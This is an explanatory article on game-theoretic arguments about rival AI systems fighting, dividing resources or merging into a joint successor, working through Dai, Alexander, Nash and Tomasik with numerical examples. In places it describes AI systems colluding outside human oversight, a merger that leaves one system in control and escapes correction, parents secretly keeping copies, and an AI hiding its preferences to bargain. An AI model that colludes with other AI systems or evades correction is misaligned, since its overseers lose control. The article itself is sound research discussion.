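# Whether rival AI systems would ally or merge, and how their chances of winning would shape the deal

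## Alliance, division and merger: the basic ideas

Since at least 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have discussed whether two AI systems that want different things would fight or make a deal if each might lose a war against the other, and what the terms of a deal would be. The discussion began on mailing lists and forums and later moved into formal papers. The question matters to anyone who expects the future to hold several powerful AI systems, because some of the proposed deals would leave a single system in control. A common suggestion is that the terms would depend on each side's chance of winning. A system with a 60 per cent chance of victory would then insist on about 60 per cent of the say over a joint successor, a new AI system that the parties design together and hand control to.

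The question matters only where the parties have both something to gain together and something to fight over. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what may go wrong when many AI systems interact, says the great majority of real interactions are of this kind. For example, two systems might want the same factories to make different products, but a war that destroyed the factories would be bad for both.

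### Putting numbers on goals

A party's wants are usually written down exactly as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number showing how much an agent wants it. Since outcomes are often uncertain, the agent compares its options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose that an AI gives utility 100 to controlling all the factories and 0 to controlling none, and that it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would leave the victor with all of them. War has an expected utility of 70, so the AI would prefer a treaty worth 75.

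- War: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70
- Treaty: 1 × 75 = 75

The AI signs. The 70 per cent is its win probability, the chance that it would prevail if the parties fought the conflict out.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms of consistency chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. These utilities have no natural zero or unit, because doubling all of them or adding ten to each would not change the agent's choices. This is harmless for one agent, but it becomes a problem when adding two agents' utilities together.

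Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two parties who might build one machine to act for both. His examples range from two nations sharing a very powerful AI system to a couple sharing a household robot. The parties have to agree on a policy, which is a rule for what the machine does in every situation it may meet. Critch assumes they will look for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The following example has four possible policies, with invented utilities for the two parties.

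| Policy | First owner | Second owner | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

R is not Pareto optimal, since both owners do better under Q. The other three policies are Pareto optimal, and Pareto optimality alone gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. The last two columns show a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, which is a single utility function made by multiplying each party's utility by a fixed weight and adding the results. A machine that maximizes this sum runs Q if the weights are equal and P if they are 0.8 and 0.2.

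What an owner gets is not proportional to its weight. In the table, any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first owner leads to Q, so that owner gains nothing by bargaining its weight up from 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.8, the second owner still holds a fifth of the weight but gets zero. The result also depends on the arbitrary units in which utilities are stated. If the first owner had stated all its utilities at ten times the size, equal weights would have led to P (50 against 38.5 for Q), although nobody's wishes had changed. The parties therefore have to agree on a scale before a figure such as "60 per cent of the weight" means anything.

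Critch nevertheless proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when some pair of weights, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, makes it the best policy by the weighted sum of the two expected utilities. (A weight of exactly zero requires a slightly looser definition of Pareto optimal, which he uses.) The proof relies on letting the machine choose at random between policies, once, at the start. If Q is removed from the table, for example, no remaining policy beats R for both owners, yet no weights select R, because P or S always scores at least 5, more than R does. But a coin toss between P and S gives each owner an expected utility of 5, which beats R for both, so R is no longer Pareto optimal. Once such mixtures are available, the region of attainable results has no dents in its outer edge, and every point on that edge is the furthest point in some direction, given by the weights.

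Two owners who accept all this can negotiate over the weights instead of arguing about thousands of particular decisions. The economist John Harsanyi had recommended a weighted sum of utilities for groups in general. Critch's main result is that a sum with fixed weights goes wrong when the owners hold different beliefs about the world.

### Three kinds of deal

The parties also have to choose what kind of deal to make. In an alliance, they agree to act together, but each remains a separate system with its own goals. Each can still turn on the other, so somebody or something has to enforce their promises for as long as the alliance is supposed to last.

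A division gives each party its own share of resources to use as it likes. The parties need not cooperate afterwards, but each has to leave the other's share alone. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example involving states. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The United States and China agree on fixed shares of all future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a lead large enough to take everything, and they install automated systems to monitor and enforce the agreement. The two sides can make this deal even if they agree about the odds, but only while the outcome is still open. The deal needs strong enforcement because a side that later pulled ahead would do better by breaking it.

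A merger goes further than an alliance or a division, because one new agent replaces all the parties and pursues an agreed mix of their goals. If the parties have handed over everything they had, none of them remains to break the deal. The difficulty is that each party must be convinced, before the handover, that the new agent will do what they agreed.

States have a similar range of options. Lake (1996), in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, arranges security relations along a line from alliances between independent states to empires in which one state controls the other. As control increases, the expected losses from opportunism fall because the partner has less room to cheat, but the burden of governing grows. Lake uses this trade-off to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union built such different relations with their halves of Europe after 1945.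 An empire differs from a merger in the sense used here because the ruling state keeps its own goals and imposes them. But nearly the same trade-off led to the first argument for mergers between AI systems, which depends entirely on the claim that the burden of governing need not grow for AIs.

### "Trade or merge?"

In *trade or merge?*, a message sent to the SL4 mailing list on 16 July, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) starts with two ordinary companies that could gain by working together. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some profitable deals because one side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the expense of getting people who act for a company to serve its interests rather than their own.

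Agency costs never go away, and they limit how large a company can usefully become. Dai returned to this point in 2019 in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, where he lists their components as monitoring and auditing, information that employees keep to themselves, and effort spent on signalling one's worth to others. He argues that these costs grow faster than the number of people involved, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. He traces the costs to differences in what people want.

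According to the 2008 message, two AIs could avoid both sets of costs by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their two utility functions and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has a single goal throughout, so it has no employees pursuing goals of their own. The two original AIs have to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thinks this is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

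Dai makes his argument in words, but a few symbols make its structure clearer. Let T be the yearly cost of trading, A the yearly agency cost inside a merged company, and V the one-off cost of agreeing on the third AI, building it and checking it. Over n years, trading costs nT and a merger of companies costs nA, so the companies should merge only if A is smaller than T, however long they expect to last. The AIs should merge if V is smaller than nT, which will be true even for an enormous V if they expect to exist for a very long time. This comparison leaves out the chance that the check gives the wrong answer. A company can sometimes undo a merger it regrets, but an AI that has handed everything to a successor with the wrong goal cannot. The check Dai describes also covers only the successor's goal, so it would not detect a parent that had secretly kept a copy of itself or some of its assets.

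Dai extends the two-party case to whole societies of AIs. He raises the possibility that, if merging is the most efficient way to cooperate, any such society will voluntarily merge until a single AI is left that maximizes a weighted average of all the original utility functions. Minds that cannot merge might achieve most of the same result by agreeing that each will rewrite itself to pursue one common goal, with a trusted third party to verify that everyone has done so. Dai expects this process to stop when two blocs remain, because no outsider is left to act as the third party.

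### What the argument assumes

A weighted average requires each AI to have a complete rule for ranking outcomes, and Dai himself saw this as the weak point. He had argued earlier that intelligence is not the same thing as optimization, which means steering the world towards outcomes that score high on some measure. His reasons seem to have been philosophical questions he wanted answered. *My answers to Wei Dai's questions* (2007), a reply to him, quotes several: how mathematics really works, how induction works, why some patterns of firing neurons feel like pain, and how morality works. An agent that is still trying to find out what is good does not yet have a complete ranking, so it could not say what the average should include on its behalf. Dai gets round this by supposing that an intelligence first satisfies the goals that do not fit the optimization picture, and that its work on the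 remaining goals can be treated as optimization. This assumes there is time to satisfy those first goals, but two AIs under threat of war may have to settle before either has answered its philosophical questions.

Merging utility functions may be impractical for modern AI systems. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum post from February 2023, argues that AIs may well have no explicit utility functions, in which case the proposal is not much better than saying that humans could merge theirs. The post compares two AIs reading each other's code to two people trying to cooperate by studying each other's brain scans, and says this would require far better interpretability, the science of working out what happens inside a trained network.

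The objection holds against the literal version of the plan, but a merger may not need an explicit formula. If each system contains some part that scores outcomes, the parties could train a successor on a weighted average of the two scores without writing down a formula for either. Someone would still have to look inside the systems to learn how the scores compare in scale, which the parties need to know to set the weights. The objection also does not apply to a case in Dai's 2019 essay on economies of scale, in which many copies of one AI all serve the same person. Those copies would avoid most of the difficulties of working together without having to combine utility functions, but they are not rivals.

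Some AIs could also be unable to merge. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, another 2019 essay, Dai restates the case for merging but thinks that a corrigible AI, one that allows a human to shut it down or change how it works, could hardly merge with one that is not. If humans could still correct the merged AI, the other AI could not count on the agreed goal surviving. If they could not, the corrigible AI would have taken the decision away from its overseers.

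### Choosing a split and enforcing it

"Trade or merge?" is almost entirely about enforcement. Dai explains how two AIs could make sure that a successor follows the agreed weights, but he does not say what the weights should be. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since two parties may both think 70–30 is a reasonable split and still go to war because neither trusts the other to keep to it, or they may have a perfect way to enforce a split and never agree on one.

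Choosing a deal is hard because there are usually many splits that both sides prefer to fighting, and among those splits, whatever one side gains the other loses. Critch warns that if the bargaining becomes too difficult or complicated, the parties are more likely to break off and build separate, competing machines. The parties may also have to bargain over more than the size of the weights. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described cases in which two rational AIs would refuse to merge into a third that maximizes a weighted sum, although they could agree on a different kind of successor.

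Enforcing a deal is hard because there may be no court or police force above the parties. This difficulty also affects how they split the resources. Suppose the resources are worth a total of 100, and the weaker party expects 30 from a war. An offer of 40 should satisfy it. But if it sees only an even chance that the stronger party will keep the bargain, and expects nothing otherwise, the offer is worth 20 to it and it will fight. The stronger party would have to promise more than 60 to overcome this doubt. That would leave the stronger party with less than 40, and even if it intends to keep its word, it may well expect more than that from a war.

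AI systems could help with both tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions that they might search more possible settlements than people can, monitor agreements and mediate. The survey adds that the motives behind a conflict also push the parties to adopt AI for their own advantage, so handing decisions to AI agents could make conflicts faster and larger.

Whether the parties ally or merge determines when they must set terms and enforce them. Allies can revise their terms as their strength changes, but they have to keep enforcing them. Parties to a merger must settle the terms and make sure they will be enforced before the handover. The original parties no longer exist after that, so one that accepted too small a weight cannot renegotiate.

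## Paperclips and thumbtacks: the 60–40 argument

Dai's message left open what weights two merging AIs should choose. Scott Alexander (2018), a psychiatrist and blogger, gave an answer that caught on. His essay *The Hour I First Believed*, published on 1 April as a half-serious speculation about God, relies partly on what he calls a values handshake, a merger in which each AI's goals count in proportion to its strength. LessWrong's topic page for the idea, *Values handshakes*, consists of his passage and a list of related posts.

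In Alexander's example, humans build an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet and are tempted to fight. Alexander lists four drawbacks of fighting. Each side might lose everything. Both would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could easily defeat it. The loser might destroy what it could not keep, in the worst case by setting off a vacuum collapse, a change in the basic state of space that would destroy the universe.

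Suppose both AIs know and agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Alexander suggests that each could then replace its own program with that of a predesigned joint successor that would make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

The risk of losing everything gives only some AIs a reason to settle. It comes with a chance of winning everything, and the win probability already accounts for both. An AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips would give up nothing to avoid such a gamble. The other three drawbacks reduce what is left after a war, so they give even this AI a reason to make a deal.

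Alexander also says that superintelligences might both be able to predict who would win, which would make fighting pointless. This fits badly with the 60–40 deal, which requires two AIs that can agree on the odds but cannot predict the result. If both could foresee a paperclip victory, the paperclip AI's chance of winning would be 100 per cent, and the thumbtack AI could offer nothing except a promise not to do damage as it lost.

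He finds that a merger has two advantages over a treaty that gives each AI half of the universe. The merged AI would present a united front to any third party, and it could use each resource for whatever it suits best. Suppose one region could yield 10 units of paperclips or 5 of thumbtacks, and another region 5 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If each AI took half of each region, each would make 7.5 units. A single AI in charge of both regions could make 10 of each. Two separate AIs could do equally well by drawing the border in the right place or by trading, so the merger's advantage here is that it saves the resources that trading would use, as Dai had argued.

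### The range of acceptable deals

Alexander does not derive the 60–40 mix. He says only that the shares would follow the parties' strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever". A simple model from the study of war shows how far the odds of winning can determine the shares. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the observation that war brings losses to both sides. Unless somebody enjoys fighting for its own sake, both sides would have been better off agreeing on the same outcome without a war, even if the winner considers the war worth fighting.

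Suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and, for now, that each AI values resources in proportion to their amount. The paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.05 from the fighting itself.

- Paperclip AI's expected result from war: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.55
- Thumbtack AI's expected result from war: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.35

These are the two reservation values, the least that each party will accept. The paperclip AI needs a share of at least 0.55 and the thumbtack AI needs at least 0.35, so the thumbtack AI will let its rival have up to 0.65. The bargaining range is therefore every split that gives the paperclip AI between 0.55 and 0.65, since each of these is at least as good as war for both.

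*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a mathematics lecture from Florida State University, derives the general rule from Fearon's model. If p is the first party's win probability and war costs the two parties c₁ and c₂, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂. Its width, c₁ + c₂, is the total they save by not fighting. If war cost nothing, the range would shrink to the single point 0.60. The split would then be 60–40, based on the odds alone, but neither AI would have a reason to prefer it to fighting.

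### Where in the range they would settle

Within the range, the two AIs still have opposite interests, since one would like 0.65 and the other 0.55. The best-known way to choose a point comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumes two highly rational parties who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He then sets conditions that their agreement should meet:

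- No other available deal is better for both.
- If the situation is the same for both parties, they gain equally.
- If some of the deals they did not choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

The result must also not depend on the units either party uses for its utilities. Nash proves that only one rule meets all these conditions. Under that rule, the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, where each party's gain is its utility from the deal minus its utility without one.

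His proof starts by choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery that gave them a small chance of that deal and otherwise the original one, and the product of their expected gains would exceed the maximum of 1. He then adds imaginary deals to the real ones to form a symmetrical set in which no deal's gains add up to more than 2. In this set, the first two conditions select the deal that gives each party 1. That deal is really available, so by the third condition the parties still choose it when the imaginary deals are removed.

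The following table applies the rule to the two AIs.

| Paperclip AI's share | Its gain over war | Thumbtack AI's gain over war | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.0021 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |

The product is largest at exactly 0.60, so the Nash solution matches Alexander's answer here. Multiplying either AI's utilities by ten would also multiply every product by ten, so 0.60 would still give the largest product. The same rescaling can change which value maximizes the weighted sum.

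If the paperclip AI would instead lose only 0.02 (c₁) by fighting and the thumbtack AI 0.08 (c₂), the reservation values become 0.58 and 0.32. The range then runs from 0.58 to 0.68, and the Nash solution moves to its midpoint, 0.63, even though the odds of victory have not changed. For parties that value resources in proportion to their amount, the first party's share is p + (c₂ − c₁)/2, provided this lies between 0 and 1. This share equals the win probability only if both sides would lose the same amount by fighting.

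An AI could therefore improve its terms without improving its chance of winning, by finding a way to reduce what its rival would gain from war. Even an AI that was certain to lose would have some bargaining power. Suppose the paperclip AI is sure to win, but the thumbtack AI could destroy a fifth of the prize while losing, without making itself any worse off. War is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If the winner believes the threat, the Nash solution gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so the loser gets a tenth of the universe for not carrying it out.

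Nash's 1950 paper covers only situations in which neither party can affect the other without its consent, such as two people deciding whether to swap belongings. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to situations where threats matter. Parties that can choose their threats have a reason to spend resources on making them worse, which reduces what the deal was meant to save. Later writers on AI have looked for bargaining rules that do not reward this. For example, a 2022 post listed by LessWrong proposes a "threat-resistant" method.

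### Attitudes to risk

So far, both AIs have valued resources in proportion to their amount, so they do not care about risk as such and gain from a deal only by avoiding the losses of a war. Tomasik (2013) makes this point in a footnote to *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, using the example of a paperclip maximizer that is twice as strong as its rival. If their goals are completely incompatible, the paperclip maximizer would be indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the resources and a two-thirds chance of getting them all. Tomasik does allow that both sides can gain by trading different kinds of resources, for example if one mainly needs planets for their metal and the other mainly needs stars for their energy.

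Many agents have diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before. One way to model this is to let utility be the square root of the share, so a quarter of the prize gives half the utility of the whole. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the prize, leaving 0.9 for the winner.

- Paperclip AI: war has an expected utility of 0.6 × √0.9 ≈ 0.569, the same as a certain share of 0.569² ≈ 0.324.
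- Thumbtack AI: war has an expected utility of 0.4 × √0.9 ≈ 0.379, the same as a certain share of 0.379² ≈ 0.144.

The paperclip AI would now accept a share as small as 0.324, even though it is the likely winner, and the thumbtack AI would let it have as much as 0.856. The next table compares this with two other attitudes to risk, at the same odds and level of destruction.

| Utility of a share x, for both AIs | Least the paperclip AI accepts | Least the thumbtack AI accepts | Paperclip AI's possible share | Nash solution |
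|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.324 | 0.144 | 0.324–0.856 | about 0.60 |
| x | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.59 |
| x² | 0.697 | 0.569 | none | none |

When both AIs dislike risk, the range is about five times as wide as when neither does, but the Nash solution hardly moves. It moves more when only one of them dislikes risk. If the thumbtack AI values resources by their square root and the paperclip AI values them in proportion to their amount, the Nash solution gives the paperclip AI about 0.71 of the resources. The thumbtack AI accepts 0.29, well below its 40 per cent chance of victory, to avoid the risk of losing everything. An AI in this position would have a reason to hide how much it disliked risk.

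Tomasik compares such deals to insurance. An insurance company does not mind the risk of one house burning down, but the owner does, so both gain when the owner pays the company to take it. His extreme case is a person who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She needs only a tiny part of the universe, so a deal that guarantees it is worth nearly as much to her as total victory.

The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler applies similar reasoning to people and states in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. If technology increased total resources by only half, one party that took most of them could leave another worse off. If the increase were enormous, even a party with a modest share would be far better off than before. Taking everything would then bring only slightly more utility than taking a reasonable share, and trying to do so would risk a conflict. Drexler's written version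 of the same title, from August 2024, concludes that greatly expanded resources could make cooperation attractive even to traditional rivals.

This argument is convincing for agents whose wants can be nearly satisfied, but it is much weaker for Alexander's two AIs, the most famous example of a value handshake. A machine that wants to convert the whole universe into paperclips presumably values the last galaxy as much as the first, so it gains relatively little from a handshake.

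The last row of the table describes agents with increasing returns, which prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average size. Tomasik's example is an agent that wants to build a happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. A guaranteed half of all matter would give it a quarter of the maximum value, whereas a 50% chance of getting everything has an expected value of half the maximum. He thinks such agents are rare. The Florida State lecture shows that a mild taste for risk narrows the bargaining range and a strong one can eliminate it. If one side has a 0.4 chance of winning and fighting would lose each side 0.2 units of utility, some splits are acceptable to both when utility is the share raised to the power 1.5, but none are when utility is the share squared.

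Even these agents could avoid a fight by drawing lots for the whole prize. A 60–40 lottery would be worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the two AIs in the last row, while war would be worth only 0.486 and 0.324 because it would destroy part of the prize. Nash explicitly allows bargains that use chance to decide who benefits. But the AI that lost the draw would have to hand over everything without a fight, even though it might still have a 40 per cent chance of winning one.

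### Compromise weighted by power

Tomasik's essay predates Alexander's. He wants to reduce suffering, and he argues that people with unusual values like his would do better to bargain with other groups than to compete for total control. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wildlife habitats. The two groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each.

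Tomasik then looks for a deal that both would prefer. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals that do not suffer. He supposes that both sides would value this outcome at about 60. Even though the example includes no cost of fighting, each side gains 10 because the two groups care most about different things.

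He also works out the case where the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. He assumes, for illustration, that if the welfarists get a utility of A, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − A²/100. The Nash solution then gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88, compared with 20 and 80 if they keep competing. The utilities can add up to more than 100 because they measure satisfaction, not shares of a fixed stock.

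If utility can pass between parties without loss, Tomasik suggests the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the group over all the orders in which the parties could join. In the example with war costs of 0.05 each, the paperclip AI adds 0.55 if it joins first, which is its value alone. If it joins second, it raises the total from 0.35 to 1, adding 0.65. The average is 0.60, the same as the Nash solution.

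Both methods start from what each side could expect if it kept fighting. Tomasik thinks this depends on a party's money, technology and political influence, and on how fast these are growing. A small movement that expects to grow should therefore not accept a deal too early. He compares it to a young company deciding whether to accept a takeover bid, and notes that the company can misjudge this. Groupon rejected a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that.

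Tomasik accepts the obvious complaint that such a rule rewards strength, and says that in compromise bargains "might makes right". A party that expects 80 from fighting will not sign a deal that gives it 50, even though most people think that everyone deserves an equal say, and he sees no way around this. He adds that a powerful party may care about the weak, in which case its share will help them.

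One of his own examples, a farmer who believes that African Americans should be slaves, shows why the complaint is serious. He says a compromise weighted by power would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because the farmer's side has so little chance of winning. But the same rule would have given slaveholders a large share in 1800, when they were powerful. The rule predicts what bargainers would accept, but it gives no reason to think the result is fair.

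Alexander suggests that strong AIs might choose to give weak ones more than their strength alone would win them. Each AI could ask what rule it would have wanted before it knew whether it would be strong or weak. It would then be generous to weaker AIs on the condition that they would have been generous to it if their positions were reversed. If every AI reasoned like this, they might maximize the total utility of all the parties, which Alexander compares to utilitarian morality. However, an AI that already knows it has a 60 per cent chance of winning would accept this argument only if it cared about how it would have fared in a situation that never arose. Even before it knew its strength, an AI that is indifferent to risk would have little to gain from such a rule. If it had an even chance of being the strong or the weak party, a rule that gave shares of 60 and 40 would be worth the same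 to it as one that always gave 50.

### What has to be true

Tomasik himself points out that if rivals could always find a deal they preferred to fighting, fights should be rare. Two evenly matched bull seals could avoid injury by dividing a harem of 100 cows equally, but seals do fight. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun control and abortion debates should redirect the spending that cancels out to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organization that arranged this.

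One of his explanations is that the two sides may disagree about their relative strength. A less effective charity would not want to admit that its dollar counts for less than its opponent's. The 60–40 argument assumes that the AIs agree on their odds. If each believed it had a 60 per cent chance of victory, each would demand at least 0.55, and no split could satisfy both.

The argument also assumes that the parties can divide the prize. An AI that wanted no thumbtacks to exist anywhere would get nothing from a deal that allowed some. Tomasik gives the human example of sacred values. Offering people money to concede one makes them less willing to compromise, although they may trade one sacred value for another. Merging may not solve this problem either, since a successor that weights the two goals 0.6 and 0.4 will not necessarily split its resources 60–40 between them.

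The deal must also be enforceable. Alexander limits his proposal to superintelligences that trust each other, and he does not explain how that trust would arise. Distance makes enforcement harder. Tomasik estimates that one round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would take 110 million years, and whoever controls a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors sent there. He suggests that the parties settle everything before they spread out, either by dividing the universe or by sending the same agreed mix of goals everywhere. With the same mix everywhere, no party could cheat by colonizing more than its share. But Tomasik thinks it would be very hard to keep the agreed goals unchanged for billions of years in machines that keep learning.

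Finally, the calculations assume only two parties. With three or more, a deal can give every party more than it would get by fighting alone and still fail, because some of them could do better by leaving together. Tomasik cites three proposals for dividing the gains among several parties when utility cannot be freely transferred between them. These can produce different divisions, and he does not know which proposal real bargainers would choose.

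## Paperclips and staples: when averaging two goals fails

Alexander's joint successor was supposed to make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The obvious way to program it, which comes from Dai's first message, is to have it maximize the sum of the two AIs' utilities, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4. But if both products take the same resources to make and each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, that machine will make no thumbtacks.

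Let x be the share of the universe that becomes paperclips, and let each AI's utility run from 0 if it gets nothing to 1 if it gets everything. The successor's utility is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest when x is 1.

| Share made into paperclips | Paperclip part of the sum | Thumbtack part of the sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
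| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Weights of 0.501 and 0.499 would give the same result. If the weights were exactly equal, the total would be 0.5 however the resources were divided, and the successor would have no reason to prefer one split over another. So no pair of weights makes it aim for 60–40. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor values a unit of paperclips as much as one and a half units of thumbtacks, so it makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI can work this out too, and it would rather take its 40 per cent chance in a war.

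### Dai's threshold example

Dai found a similar problem less than two months after proposing the weighted average. In his example, from September 2008, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. An equal division would therefore be as bad for both as losing.

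Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI build a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities. It can get a utility of 1 from paperclips or from staples, but not both, so it will pursue only the goal more likely to succeed. If its chance of success would be 95 per cent with paperclips and 94 per cent with staples, it will pursue paperclips, and the staple AI's chance of success will be zero. Raising the weight on staples from 0.50 to 0.51 only makes the successor pursue staples instead, because their weighted expected utility is then 0.479, against 0.466 for paperclips.

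If the AIs knew these chances in advance, the staple AI would refuse to merge. Dai thinks it should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 per cent chance of success by its own original standard. That figure applies when the two AIs are about equally strong. A staple AI with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war would accept a 30 per cent chance from the merger.

If neither AI could tell which goal would be easier, and each gave its own a 50% chance, both could still agree to merge and accept the successor as a kind of accidental lottery. But each would have a reason to find out which goal was easier before agreeing.

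### Why the successor cannot prefer a coin toss

Both AIs could accept a fair coin toss to decide which goal the successor would pursue. But Dai points out that a successor that maximizes expected utility can never strictly prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss's utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and so cannot exceed the larger one. If the successor gives paperclips 0.95 and staples 0.94, the toss is worth 0.945 to it, so it will skip the toss and make paperclips. If it values them equally, the toss is worth the same as either, so it has no reason to toss the coin.

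The two parents, however, both gain from merging only if the successor tosses the coin, because each would veto a successor certain to make the other's product. Dai concludes that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may refuse to merge into a third rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. He suspects that decision theory was created to guide individuals, while AIs may have to represent the beliefs and interests of groups, and that rationality therefore needs a broader definition.

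### Drawing lots before the merger

The parents can use a coin toss without building an irrational machine, by choosing the successor's goal at random before it starts to pursue anything. The successor then maximizes either paperclips or staples. Dai is still right about the arrangement as a whole, since the two parents together have chosen a lottery in preference to either of its outcomes, but no single machine has to have that preference.

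A lottery lets the parties divide chances when they cannot usefully divide resources. Suppose the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the war would do too much damage for either side to reach its target. War then gives the paperclip AI a 54 per cent chance of reaching its target and the staple AI a 36 per cent chance. Both would prefer any lottery that gave the paperclip AI between a 54 and a 64 per cent chance, so there is a bargaining range, just as there is when dividing shares. States fighting over something they cannot split could in principle use a lottery too.

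If both parents still exist when the draw takes place, the loser may fight anyway. A staple AI that accepted a win but went to war after a loss would have a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 chance of victory, ignoring the damage from the war. The paperclip AI would foresee this and refuse to take part. If both parents hand over their resources and shut down before the draw, neither can contest the result.

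They also need a draw that neither can rig. For example, each AI could pick a number from 0 to 99 at random and seal it before seeing the other's number. The successor would add the two numbers, keep the last two digits, and adopt the paperclip goal if the result was between 0 and 59. The result is random as long as at least one of the AIs picks its number at random.

AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount lose nothing from the lottery, but AIs with diminishing returns would do better with a guaranteed split. If utility is the square root of the share, the lottery gives the two parties expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while a guaranteed 60–40 split gives them about 0.77 and 0.63.

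### Fixing the shares

A more direct fix is to give the successor a rule to devote 60 per cent of resources to paperclips and 40 per cent to thumbtacks. This produces the mix Alexander described. It does not help Dai's two AIs, because a 60–40 split would give the paperclip AI all it wants and the staple AI nothing.

The parents can even express the rule as a utility function, by setting the successor's utility to the paperclip share divided by 0.6 or the thumbtack share divided by 0.4, whichever is lower. This reaches its maximum of 1 only at a 60–40 split. But such a successor will sometimes do things both parents would have objected to. Suppose making two products wastes 5 per cent of all resources, while making one wastes nothing. The split then yields shares of 0.57 and 0.38. Both parents would prefer a 60–40 lottery between the two products, which would give them expected shares of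 0.60 and 0.40. The successor chooses the split, because it gives the split a utility of 0.95 and a universe with only one product a utility of 0.

Both sides might reasonably accept a 5 per cent loss in return for a simple rule they can check. The loss could be much larger if some resources were far better suited to one product. Applying the 60–40 split to every region separately would then waste much of what the merger was supposed to save.

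### Diminishing returns

The weighted sum works much better for AIs with diminishing returns. The successor starts with paperclips because they have the higher weight. As their share grows, each additional paperclip adds less to the sum, until a staple adds more despite its lower weight. With square-root utilities, the successor maximizes 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x), where x is the share of resources spent on paperclips. The sum is largest when a little more spending on either product would add the same amount. This happens when 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x), which gives x = 9/13, or about 0.69.

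| Utility of a share x, for both AIs | Paperclip share chosen with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|
| x | 1.00 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 0.98 |
| √x | 0.69 |
| log x | 0.60 |
| −1/x | 0.55 |

The shares equal the weights only for logarithmic utility, where every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. With only slightly diminishing returns, as in the second row, the thumbtack AI would get less than 2 per cent of the universe.

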